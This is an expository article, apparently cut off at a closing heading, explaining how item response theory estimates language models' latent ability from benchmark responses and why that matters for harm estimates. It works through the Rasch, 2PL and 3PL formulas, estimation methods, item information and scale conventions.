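# Item response theory and language model benchmarks: measuring latent ability for use in harm estimates

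## What does a percent-correct score leave out?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that use the pattern of right and wrong answers on a test to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Statisticians and psychologists developed it for human exams in the middle of the twentieth century. Over the past decade, computer scientists have applied it to machine learning, and they now use it to analyze the test results of large language models. Most published results for language models are simpler and give only the percentage of questions the model got right. The choice between the two methods matters a good deal when people use test results to judge how much harm a model could help someone do.

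A *benchmark* is a set of questions or tasks, called *items*, with a rule for scoring the answers. An item can be a multiple-choice chemistry question, a programming exercise, or a longer task such as breaking into a practice computer. Running several models on a benchmark produces a *response matrix*, a table with one row per model and one column per item, in which 1 means a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. The dimensions of this table vary widely. *Data*, a Stanford University textbook chapter that catalogues 84 benchmarks, lists 48 models by 12,257 items for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but 8 models by 40 items for CyBench, a set of hacking challenges.

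An invented matrix of three models and four items is enough to show what happens when someone boils a row down to one number:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

*Percent correct* is the share of items that a model solves, with every item counting equally. Models A and B both score 50%, although they solved different items. Suppose that a hundred other models had tried the same benchmark, and that 80 of them solved item 2 but only 10 solved item 3. Model B's result would then be rare, because it missed item 2 but solved item 3. Model B may be the stronger model and have made one error on an easy item, or it may have solved item 3 through a lucky guess or because the item was in its training data. The 50% score does not distinguish between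 these explanations.

B does not necessarily deserve the higher mark. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, set out a proof that in the simplest IRT model the number of right answers contains all the information the answers give about ability, so A and B would tie there too. Which items a system solved matters when some items separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others do. Averaging a column, which gives the share of systems that solved an item, also loses information. As Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, an item that 10% of systems solve may be one that only the best systems can manage, or one that any system occasionally gets right by accident. The second kind is useless for telling good systems from bad, but it has the same column average as the first.

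Percent correct also doesn't show how hard the items were. A model can score 90% on school arithmetic and 30% on research mathematics, and a reader who does not know the benchmarks can learn little from either score. Question writers' difficulty labels are a poor substitute for measured difficulty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 22 language models answer the 198 hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond and used the answers to estimate how difficult each question was for them. These estimates were only weakly related to the writers' labels, according to NIST's *New Report* on this work.

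Leaderboards often print a percent-correct score without its uncertainty. For a score *s* on *n* items, the usual estimate of the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). A score of 50% on four items has a standard error of 25 percentage points, which makes the ranking in the table above worthless. With 198 items, the standard error is still about 3.6 points, so a 95% interval around the same score runs from roughly 43% to 57%.

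The right interval depends on which kind of accuracy someone wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST publication, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The formula above suits generalized accuracy and overstates the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the wider population. Anyone worried about misuse needs at least generalized accuracy, because attackers' questions are not limited to those in the benchmark.

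Equal averages can also hide different kinds of failure. NIST describes two tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On the table task, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, but their performance differed a lot between questions. On the logic task, their answers to the same question varied more. The two scores are not equivalent for misuse, because a person who can ask a model repeatedly can get past an inconsistent failure but not a consistent one.

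### The ceiling and the floor

These losses are worst at the two ends of the scale. A benchmark is *saturated* when the top models all score near 100%, so that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is across 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error, then converted the result to a saturation index from 0 to 1, where 0.7 means a gap of about 0.6 standard errors. The index was at least 0.7 on 29 benchmarks and at least 0.9 on 14.

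The count of 29 depends on how the researchers calculated their standard errors. They deliberately reduced the effect of benchmark size, and when they used the full number of items instead, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same band of the index, though the order from least to most saturated hardly changed. Their index can also be high when the leading models have similar scores well below 100%, which they prefer to call stagnation. Older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

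A benchmark can saturate within a few years. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) used 18 models' answers to compare 29 datasets, and placed HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, among the best for telling strong models apart. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) listed HellaSwag among the comparatively easy benchmarks, with many items that strong models solve readily. The same has happened to SWE-bench Verified, a more demanding set of 500 real software problems. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites the finding that statistical tests can no longer rank the benchmark's top entries.

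If a benchmark is a fair sample of some task and every leading model scores near the top, then the models can do the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. But a full score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because it shows that the model has passed the level of the hardest items but not by how much.

The opposite condition is the *floor*, where a benchmark is so hard that a weak model and a very weak one both score 0%. The standard-error formula gives an error of zero at this score, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. A model with a 7% chance of solving each of 40 tasks would fail all 40 about one time in twenty. The floor matters little in ordinary product comparisons, but for dangerous tasks it is a bigger problem than the ceiling, because a model close to succeeding and a model nowhere near it can both score 0%.

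A benchmark can also miss differences in the middle of the skill range if it has few items of matching difficulty. *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which skill and difficulty share one scale. One third of the items are easy (difficulty 0 to 1), one third medium (2 to 3) and one third hard (6 to 7). The leading system has skill 4. A challenger with skill 5 is better, but it solves nearly the same easy and medium items and fails nearly all the hard ones, so its score is barely higher. It will not reliably take first place until its skill exceeds 6. If skill rose steadily from 4 to above 6, scores would therefore appear to plateau and then suddenly jump.

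### Why harm estimates need a measurement

A risk model is a calculation that breaks a possible harm into numbers that someone can try to estimate. In a simplified example with made-up figures, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into the networks of small firms, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $1 million a year. The three inputs are *harm parameters*, the numbers that determine the expected harm. If a language model helps the criminals find weak points and their success rate rises to 5%, the expected loss becomes $2.5 million. The *uplift* is the change in a harm parameter that comes from access to the model, here an increase of 3 percentage points in the chance of success.

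When a developer releases a new model, nobody has yet seen criminals use it. Measuring directly how much it would help them means recruiting people, giving only some of them the model, and comparing how often each group succeeds at a safe imitation of the real task. Such trials are slow and expensive, and new models arrive every few months. Benchmark results are available within days, so an analyst will be tempted to write a rule such as "if the model scores this much, set the attacker's chance of success to that much". The score is then the *conditioning variable*, the measurement that the parameter (here, the chance of success) depends on.

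If that variable is percent correct, its defects carry over to the harm estimate. Suppose the old model scored 96% on a hacking benchmark and the new one scores 98%. The estimate will hardly change, whether the new model is slightly or vastly more useful to an attacker. If both score 0%, the estimate will not change at all. And once the evaluators switch to a harder benchmark, on which the new model scores 40%, the rule no longer applies, because 40% on the new items may reflect more skill than 96% on the old ones.

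Test scores of any form also don't measure harm directly. Stanford University's chapter describes WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, as a test of hazardous knowledge that serves as a proxy for the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that knows the answers may still be a poor guide to someone working in a laboratory, and better statistics on the same answers cannot show whether it is.

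### Latent ability, from exams to machines

IRT instead estimates each model's *latent ability*, usually written θ (theta), which nobody observes directly and which has to be inferred from the model's pattern of answers. It places items on the same scale according to their difficulty, and a model's chance of solving an item rises as its ability passes that difficulty. The scale has no built-in maximum, so harder items can extend it upwards. In principle, the abilities of two models can be compared even if they took different benchmarks. But IRT can't supply information that the answers lack. If a model solves every item, its answers show only that its ability lies somewhere above the difficulty of the hardest one.

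Exam boards faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did, because candidates who sit a test in different months see different questions but still expect comparable marks. Truong and Koyejo trace the mathematics back to Louis Thurstone, who showed in 1927 how to place subjective judgements on a numerical scale by analysing comparisons between pairs. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of the models still in use, along with what became its guiding principle, that a comparison between two people should not depend on which questions they answered. Frederic Lord, at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, developed the theory in parallel. In 1968 Allan Birnbaum described how to estimate abilities and item properties together when both are unknown, by alternately fixing one set and estimating the other. IRT became widely used only when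 computing became cheap in the 1970s and 1980s. The SAT, the Graduate Record Examinations and the English test TOEFL all came to draw on it.

Researchers began applying item response theory to machine learning recently, but the systems in the early studies are long obsolete. After a small trial with a single technique, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues treated 128 classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) as the test-takers and the individual cases in a dataset as the items. They added seven artificial classifiers, including one that was always right and one that was always wrong, and reported that some of the resulting estimates were hard to interpret.

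In the same year, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) applied the method to language processing in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. Nearly a thousand online workers judged each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The researchers kept the 124 pairs that fitted their IRT models and used them to rank a neural network against the workers. On the easier pairs in which one sentence implied the other, the network had an accuracy of 96.5% but ranked only at the 45th percentile, because people found those pairs easy too. On the harder contradictions its accuracy was 78.9%, which put it at the 96th percentile.

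Later researchers mostly used answers from other machines, which is far cheaper than paying a thousand people but makes ability relative to whichever machines took part. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) applied IRT to game-playing programs, with whole video games as the items, and warned in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* that the estimates may change when the set of systems or problems changes. Rodriguez and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 161 systems and 11,873 items from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. When they ranked the systems on small samples of the items, the IRT rankings agreed with each other better than rankings by accuracy did. They described the gain in reliability as modest. It was largest for the smallest samples, where evaluators need it most.

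By 2026 researchers were applying the method to dangerous and unwanted behaviour, as the title of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) indicates. But ranking reading programs more consistently is very different from estimating an attacker's chance of success. How well can latent ability be measured when the test-takers are a few dozen language models that their developers keep replacing? And if it can be measured well, should estimates of harm rely on it?

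## How do right and wrong answers become an ability estimate?

An IRT analysis starts from a formula for the chance that a model of a given ability solves a given item. A computer then searches for the abilities and item properties that best account for the response matrix. The formulas are short and decades old. Most of the practical difficulty is in the search, because statisticians designed the standard methods for thousands of students answering a few dozen questions, while language model benchmarks usually have few models answering many questions.

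### The formulas

The simplest formula is Georg Rasch's, which psychometricians also call the one-parameter model. It gives each language model an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*:

*P* = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty and to 88% if it is two units above, and falls to 27% if it is one unit below.

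Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, about 2.7, on every item. On an item of difficulty 5, models with abilities of 1 and 2 have success chances of only 1.8% and 4.7%, but the second model's odds are still about 2.7 times the first's, as they would be on an easy item. This constant ratio is how the model implements Rasch's principle that a comparison between test-takers should not depend on which questions they answered.

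The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination *a* for each item:

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

The higher *a* is, the more steeply the chance of success rises with ability near the item's difficulty. When *a* = 1 for every item, the formula reduces to Rasch's.

On a multiple-choice test, even a hopeless test-taker gets some answers right. The three-parameter model (3PL) therefore adds a floor *c*, the chance of success by guessing, which is around 0.25 for a question with four options:

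*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

The table gives the chance of success on an item of difficulty 1 under each formula.

| Ability θ | One-parameter | Two-parameter (*a* = 1.5) | Three-parameter (*a* = 1.5, *c* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 5% | 29% |
| 0 | 27% | 18% | 39% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 73% | 82% | 86% |
| 3 | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| 4 | 95% | 99% | 99% |

Between abilities 0 and 2, the chance of a correct answer rises by 64 percentage points under the two-parameter formula with *a* = 1.5, but by only 46 under the one-parameter formula. Between abilities 3 and 4, it rises by about 4 points under the two-parameter formula and 7 under the one-parameter formula. A sharply discriminating item is therefore better than a less discriminating one at separating models near its difficulty, but worse at separating models far from it.

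The best formula for language models depends partly on the test's format. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted several formulas to eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the one-parameter model on all eight. Adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark by a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, and on none by a stricter criterion. But those benchmarks score free-form replies, where guessing has little meaning.

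Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared the two-parameter and three-parameter formulas on translated versions of two tests that about 100 models had taken. They used each formula to select the more informative half of the items. The median overlap between the two selections was 92% on open-ended arithmetic problems but only 59% on multiple-choice knowledge questions, so whether the analyst allows for guessing matters on the multiple-choice test.

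### What the formulas assume

All three formulas use a single ability value for each model across every item. If a benchmark mixes mathematics with coding and some models are strong in one and weak in the other, one number cannot describe those models properly.

The standard analysis also assumes *local independence*, which means that answers are independent of each other among models of equal ability. If we already know a model's θ, learning that it solved item 7 should not change our forecast for item 8. Stanford's *Models*, a textbook chapter on these formulas, gives the example of several questions about one reading passage. A model that misreads the passage may miss all of them. The analysis would count ten such questions as ten pieces of evidence when they are closer to one, which makes the error bars too narrow. Analysts can check for this by testing whether pairs of items still correlate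 after accounting for ability. Leaving out a second ability, such as mathematics, also produces these correlations, because the mathematics items will correlate more than θ alone can explain.

Finally, the chance of success must never fall as ability rises, so *a* must be positive in the formulas. A wrong answer key breaks this rule, because the strongest models give the correct answer and are marked wrong. Stanford describes a search of nine benchmarks for items with suspicious correlations, in which human experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious items in a benchmark were invalid. Refusals could also break the rule on dangerous tasks, for example if the most capable models decline a hacking exercise more often than weaker models do.

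Unlike a person, a language model can answer the same question a hundred times without remembering earlier attempts, so researchers can estimate the probability *P* directly and test whether the formulas hold, as Stanford points out. Most response matrices contain only one answer per cell, however, so a fitted *P* of 50% may mean either that a model succeeds on half of its attempts, or that half of all models with that ability always succeed and the other half always fail.

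### The likelihood of a response matrix

Let *xᵢⱼ* be 1 if model *i* solved item *j* and 0 if it did not, and let *Pᵢⱼ* be the chance of success according to the formula. Because of local independence, the probability of the whole matrix is the product of the probabilities of its cells:

*L* = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ [*xᵢⱼPᵢⱼ* + (1 − *xᵢⱼ*)(1 − *Pᵢⱼ*)]

Each correct answer multiplies *L* by *P*, and each wrong one multiplies it by 1 − *P*. Statisticians call *L* the *likelihood* when they hold the answers constant and vary the abilities and item parameters. Fitting by *maximum likelihood* means finding the abilities and item parameters that make *L* largest.

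Suppose three items have known difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 under the Rasch formula, and a model solves the first two and fails the third. If the model's ability were 0, the probability of these answers would be 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73 = 0.27. For an ability of 1 it would be 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.50 = 0.32, and for an ability of 2 it would be 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.23. The probability is highest at an ability of about 0.80, which is the maximum likelihood estimate.

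The log-likelihood peaks where its slope with respect to θ is zero. In the two-parameter model, this slope is the sum of *a*(*x* − *P*) over the items. The estimate is therefore the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number, with each item weighted by its discrimination. The Rasch formula weights all items equally, so only the number of correct answers affects the estimate. Under the two-parameter formula, two language models with the same number of correct answers can receive different ability estimates, as *Position* (2025) points out.

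If a model never attempted an item, that empty cell drops out of the product. In an example from Truong and Koyejo, the matrix for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench covers 72 models and 1,055 problems and is 88.8% full, because the older models faced earlier and smaller sets of problems. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Item Response Theory*, a review of the field, that test-takers who saw different items can still be placed on one scale if the sets overlap enough. *An Efficient Joint Learning Approach for Item Response Theory* proposes a new algorithm for very sparse matrices because, it argues, existing methods generally perform poorly on them.

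In practice the item parameters are unknown too. If the abilities were known, an analyst could estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination by fitting a logistic curve to the models' right and wrong answers against their abilities. Birnbaum's method, called *joint maximum likelihood*, alternates between estimating the abilities and estimating the item parameters. It is fast, but if the number of items is fixed, adding test-takers does not make the item estimates converge on the true values, because each new test-taker adds another unknown ability. Chen and colleagues show that this problem shrinks when there are many items and many test-takers.

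Language model benchmarks have many items but few test-takers. In the MMLU-Pro matrix, each model's ability is estimated from 12,257 answers, but each item's difficulty and discrimination are estimated from only 48. *Model or Scaffold?* cites a warning that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate item parameters well.

Some patterns of answers have no finite estimate. If a model solves every item, the likelihood keeps rising as θ goes to infinity. If every model solves an item, the item's estimated difficulty goes to minus infinity. If every model above a certain ability solves an item and every model below it fails, the item's estimated discrimination grows without limit. These patterns occur more often when the group of models is smaller.

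### Ways to estimate the parameters, and what they cost

*Marginal maximum likelihood* is the most common method for calibrating human exams. It treats the abilities as random draws from a population, usually a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each model it averages the likelihood of that model's answers over all possible abilities, giving more weight to the common ones. The individual abilities disappear from the calculation, and only the item parameters remain to be found. The usual procedure is the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm:

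1. Start with rough guesses for every item's difficulty and discrimination.
2. For each model, use its answers and the current guesses to work out how probable each ability is on a grid of, say, 20 values.
3. Refit each item's curve, spreading each model over the grid in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the item parameters stop changing.
5. Hold the item parameters constant and estimate each model's ability from its own answers.

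*Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) describes the algorithm as extremely fast on small and medium-sized data. The computation required rises steeply with the number of abilities estimated per model, because a grid with 20 values for each ability has 400 points for two abilities and 8,000 for three. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) reviews variants that replace the grid with random draws. The assumption that abilities follow a bell curve is also doubtful for language models, which may fall into clusters. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues compared four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions and found that the classical tools can become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the faster ones can be unreliable when there are few models or their abilities do not follow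 a bell curve.

*Maximum a posteriori* estimation (MAP) multiplies the likelihood by a *prior*, a distribution of how plausible each ability value was before anyone saw the answers, and picks the ability value where the product is highest. In the three-item example, a standard bell-curve prior lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.30. If the model had solved all three items, the maximum likelihood estimate would be infinite, while the MAP estimate would be 0.93. With hundreds of well-matched items, the prior makes little difference. But if a model solves every item, the estimate depends on the prior however long the test is.

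Priors on the item parameters keep the discrimination and difficulty estimates from diverging. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used such priors with marginal maximum likelihood because fits without them are usually unstable with so few test-takers. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation takes little computation, since it needs only an ordinary search for a peak, but it yields a single best value, so the analyst has to work out the uncertainty separately.

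*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) produces an estimate together with its uncertainty. The computer starts from some set of values for all the abilities and item parameters, proposes a random change, and checks whether the new set is more probable given the answers and the priors. It always accepts a more probable set and sometimes accepts a less probable one. After thousands of steps, the sets visited form a sample of values compatible with the data. The spread of a language model's θ in this sample includes the uncertainty about the items, which simpler methods often leave out. MCMC is slow because every step requires new likelihood calculations. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used it to fit a two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, with answers from 102 language models. To score a new language model, they kept the item parameters constant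 and switched to MAP, which avoids repeating the slow sampling.

*Variational inference* replaces the long random walk with an approximation. It typically assumes that the uncertainty about each parameter has a simple shape, such as a separate bell curve. It then adjusts the center and width of each curve until together they match the true distribution as closely as possible. It can run on graphics processors, so it suits large benchmarks. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes fitting a one-parameter model to each of three datasets this way, using the free software package py-irt.

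Separate bell curves ignore the correlation between errors in abilities and difficulties, so the reported uncertainty is often too small. Dhar and colleagues had around 100 models and found that variational inference and MAP gave nearly the same results for the one-parameter formula. For the two richer formulas, the prior in the variational method overwhelmed the data, so they used MAP.

Neural estimators are the newest option. Zhou and colleagues built PSN-IRT, which consists of two small neural networks. One takes the identity of a language model and outputs its ability. The other takes the identity of an item and outputs its difficulty, discrimination, guessing rate and a fourth parameter *d*, the highest chance of success that even an excellent model can reach. A final layer combines them:

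*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*)σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Training adjusts both networks together to predict which answers are right and which are wrong. It minimizes the negative logarithm of the likelihood, averaged over the answers, so PSN-IRT optimizes much the same quantity as maximum likelihood, but does so by training networks.

PSN-IRT correctly predicted whether answers held back from training were right or wrong 80% of the time, compared with 72% for maximum likelihood with the same four-parameter formula. When the researchers split the test data in half and compared the rankings from the two halves, the rank correlation was 1.00 for PSN-IRT and 0.97 for maximum likelihood. With only 12 language models in the study, 0.97 means that one pair of models changed places, so the difference is weak evidence that PSN-IRT produces a more stable ranking. Each item's four parameters also depended on answers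 from at most 12 models, and analyzing new items requires retraining the networks.

### Why the error bars widen at the ends

The precision of an ability estimate depends on how sharply the likelihood peaks. In the two-parameter model, one answer contributes *a*(*x* − *P*) to the slope of the log-likelihood. As θ rises, *P* rises at the rate *aP*(1 − *P*), so the slope falls at the rate

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

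This is the item's *information* at that ability. It doesn't depend on whether the answer was right or wrong. It is greatest when *P* is 50%, where it equals *a*²/4, so an item provides the most information about models whose ability matches its difficulty. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information at that point. Local independence allows the analyst to add up the information from all the items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately

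SE = 1/√(sum of information)

The next table applies this to an invented test of 40 items, all with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.

| Ability θ | Chance of solving each item | Information per item | Standard error from 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 0.006 | 2.1 |

The errors are symmetric, so a model at −3 also has a standard error of 2.1. They are large at the extremes because models of different ability tend to get the same score. For example, a model with an ability of 4 has a 64% chance of solving all 40 items, and a model with an ability of 5 has a 91% chance, so a perfect score barely helps to tell them apart. The usual standard error for percent correct is zero at a perfect score, but the standard error for ability grows without limit as a model's ability moves further from the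 difficulty of the items. This is a much better description of what the test has established.

Adding more items of the same kind is inefficient. For a model at ability 4, one new item with a difficulty of 4 and the same discrimination provides as much information as 23 of the old ones. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run in which a model's ability rose steadily from −7 to 7, and found that the most informative HellaSwag items changed from very easy to very difficult.

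Existing benchmarks often lack difficult items. Zhou and colleagues estimated that item difficulties in 11 popular benchmarks rarely exceeded 1, while the strongest models in their sample had abilities well above 3. When a model's ability is two units above an item's difficulty, an item with *a* = 1.5 provides less than a fifth of its maximum information.

Guessing further reduces the information each item provides, especially for weak models. If the items in the table were multiple-choice questions with *c* = 0.25, the information from each would fall from 0.56 to 0.34 for a model at ability 1. For a model at −1 it would fall from 0.10 to 0.013, because most of that model's correct answers would be lucky guesses.

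These standard errors can still be too small because the formula treats the item parameters as exactly known, although they are estimates themselves. A prior can hide more of the uncertainty. With a standard normal prior, the uncertainty from the two-parameter model never exceeds 1, even when a language model's answers show almost nothing about its upper limit. A narrow error bar at the top of the scale may therefore come from the prior rather than the test.

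### A scale without a natural zero or unit

The formulas depend on θ and *b* only through *a*(θ − *b*). Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves this unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every discrimination. Take a model with an ability of 2 and an item with *b* = 1 and *a* = 1.5. If we double the ability and difficulty, halve the discrimination, and then add 10 to the ability and difficulty, the ability is 14, the difficulty 12 and the discrimination 0.75. *a*(θ − *b*) is still 1.5, and the chance of success is still 82%. The two sets of numbers make identical predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right. *Matrix Decomposition Perspective for Accuracy Assessment of Item Response Theory* (2022) gives this ambiguity as one reason why estimating all the abilities and item parameters at once is difficult.

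Analysts therefore choose a zero and a unit by convention, most often by giving the abilities in the calibration group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 2 then means two standard deviations above that group's average. If someone adds stronger models and refits the scale, an unchanged model's θ will fall unless the analyst ties the new scale to the old one through shared items or models. Published discriminations also depend on whether the formula includes a scaling constant. *Matrix Decomposition Perspective* multiplies *a* by 1.7, so an item with a discrimination of 1.5 without the constant has a discrimination of 0.88 with it.

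Since the zero is arbitrary, a model with θ = 2 is not twice as able as one with θ = 1, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. There is more disagreement about whether equal differences in θ mean equal differences in ability. Under the Rasch formula, a gap of one unit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every item. Under the two-parameter formula, the same gap multiplies the odds by 4.5 on an item with *a* = 1.5 but by only 1.6 on an item with *a* = 0.5. Stanford concludes that treating the distances as real is justified only when the data fit the Rasch model, and that equal spacing in the two-parameter model is a stipulation. Defenders of the two-parameter model reply that it is good enough for ranking models and choosing items, and that discarding items until the rest fit the Rasch formula wastes information.

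This dispute doesn't affect rankings, but it may affect harm estimates. A rule that adds 3 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success for each unit of θ depends on the distances between ability scores as well as their order. Those distances depend on choosing a logistic curve. If each item's curve could take any rising shape, an analyst could stretch one part of the ability scale and compress another, adjust the curves to match, and predict the same answers.

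Because the zero and unit of θ are arbitrary, an analyst who writes a rule such as "at θ = 2, set the attacker's chance of success to 5%" has to publish the item parameters with it. Another team that calibrates the same items on a stronger group of models may give the same system a θ of 1 instead of 2.

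## When does ability differ from percent correct?

If every language model answers the same items and the Rasch formula holds, ability and percent correct rank the models identically, and only the spacing of the scores differs. This follows from the likelihood, and the same algebra shows what happens when items differ in discrimination.

### What the estimate depends on

Write exp(*z*) for e to the power *z*. Under the two-parameter formula, a model solves an item with probability exp[*a*(θ − *b*)] / (1 + exp[*a*(θ − *b*)]) and fails it with probability 1 / (1 + exp[*a*(θ − *b*)]). As before, *x* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying the probabilities of a model's answers over all the items gives

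*L*(θ) = exp(θ × Σ*ax*) × exp(−Σ*abx*) / ∏(1 + exp[*a*(θ − *b*)])

The first factor depends on the answers only through Σ*ax*, the sum of the discriminations of the items that the model solved. The second factor contains the answers but not θ, so it scales the likelihood curve without moving its peak. The denominator depends on θ but is the same for any set of answers. Two models with the same Σ*ax* therefore get the same ability estimate, whichever items they solved. *Some Latent Trait Models* (Birnbaum, 1968) factored the likelihood this way.

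Statisticians call a quantity like Σ*ax* a *sufficient statistic*. *Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?* quotes Ronald Fisher's 1922 statement that such a statistic should "summarize the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample". Under the Rasch formula every *a* is 1, so the sufficient statistic is the number of correct answers, and more correct answers always mean a higher estimate.

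In real results, ability and percent correct can rank models almost identically. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of what language models know about different cultures in different languages, compared the two measures within each of its sets of questions. The rank correlation was 0.9999, and the ordinary correlation, which also reflects the spacing between scores, averaged 0.996. Ability was useful there mainly for comparing results between sets of different difficulty.

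Birnbaum illustrated the two-parameter weighting with an extreme example of four items, two with a discrimination of 100 and two with a discrimination of 1. The possible weighted totals are 0, 1, 2, 100, 101, 102, 200, 201 and 202, so people are ranked first by how many of the two high-discrimination items they get right, and the other two items only separate people who tie on those. To check whether real items differ in discrimination, he looked at data on 3,805 people and five language tests. The correlation between item and test score varied across items at least five times as much as sampling error could explain.

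Difficulty does not appear in Σ*ax*, although many explanations of IRT suggest that it should. Under the two-parameter formula, if two models answered the same items, solving a hard item raises the ability estimate more than solving an easy one only if the hard item also discriminates better. If a model solves the hard item but misses the easy one, both results are unexpected, and their effects on the estimate cancel when the items discriminate equally well. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two models with the same accuracy of 83.3% but different abilities, and instead treats correct answers to difficult items as strong evidence of high ability. In that paper, ranking models by ability instead of accuracy moved 23% of them more than ten places on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag.

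Under the three-parameter formula, difficulty does matter, but a weak model gets less credit for solving a hard item, because it probably guessed. On a multiple-choice item with *a* = 1.5, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.25, a correct answer from a model with an ability of −1 gets only about a sixth of the weight it would get from a very strong model.

### A five-item example

Suppose that three models answer five items with known discriminations and difficulties.

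| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Percent correct | Σ*ax* | Ability (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination *a* | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | | | |
| Difficulty *b* | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | | | |
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 2.5 | 0.59 (0.94) |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 4.0 | 1.68 (0.80) |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 3.5 | 1.35 (0.82) |

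Model A's maximum likelihood estimate is θ = 0.59, the ability at which the expected value of Σ*ax* is 2.5. At that ability, its chances of solving the five items are 78%, 83%, 64%, 35% and 6%. Multiplying each chance by the item's discrimination and adding the results gives 2.5. The same method gives model B an ability of 1.68. If all five discriminations were 1, A and B would both have an ability of 0.59, with a standard error of 1.10.

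Model C solved two items and model A solved three, but C has a higher estimated ability because the items it solved discriminate better. If all the items discriminated equally, C would have an estimated ability of −0.59 and rank below A.

These differences are not good evidence that B is better than A. The gap between A and B is 1.09, with a standard error of √(0.94² + 0.80²), or about 1.23. If the test had five copies of each item and the models kept the same pattern of successes, the gap would be about two standard errors, which is the usual threshold.

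Model B's answers are also suspicious. A model with A's estimated ability has about a 26% chance of producing exactly A's pattern of answers. The corresponding chance for B is 0.2%, because B missed two items that it should have found fairly easy and solved the two hardest. The ability estimate does not reflect how unlikely the pattern is. B would still get the higher estimate if items 4 and 5 had been in its training data, so analysts need a separate check for improbable patterns.

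### The case for counting correct answers

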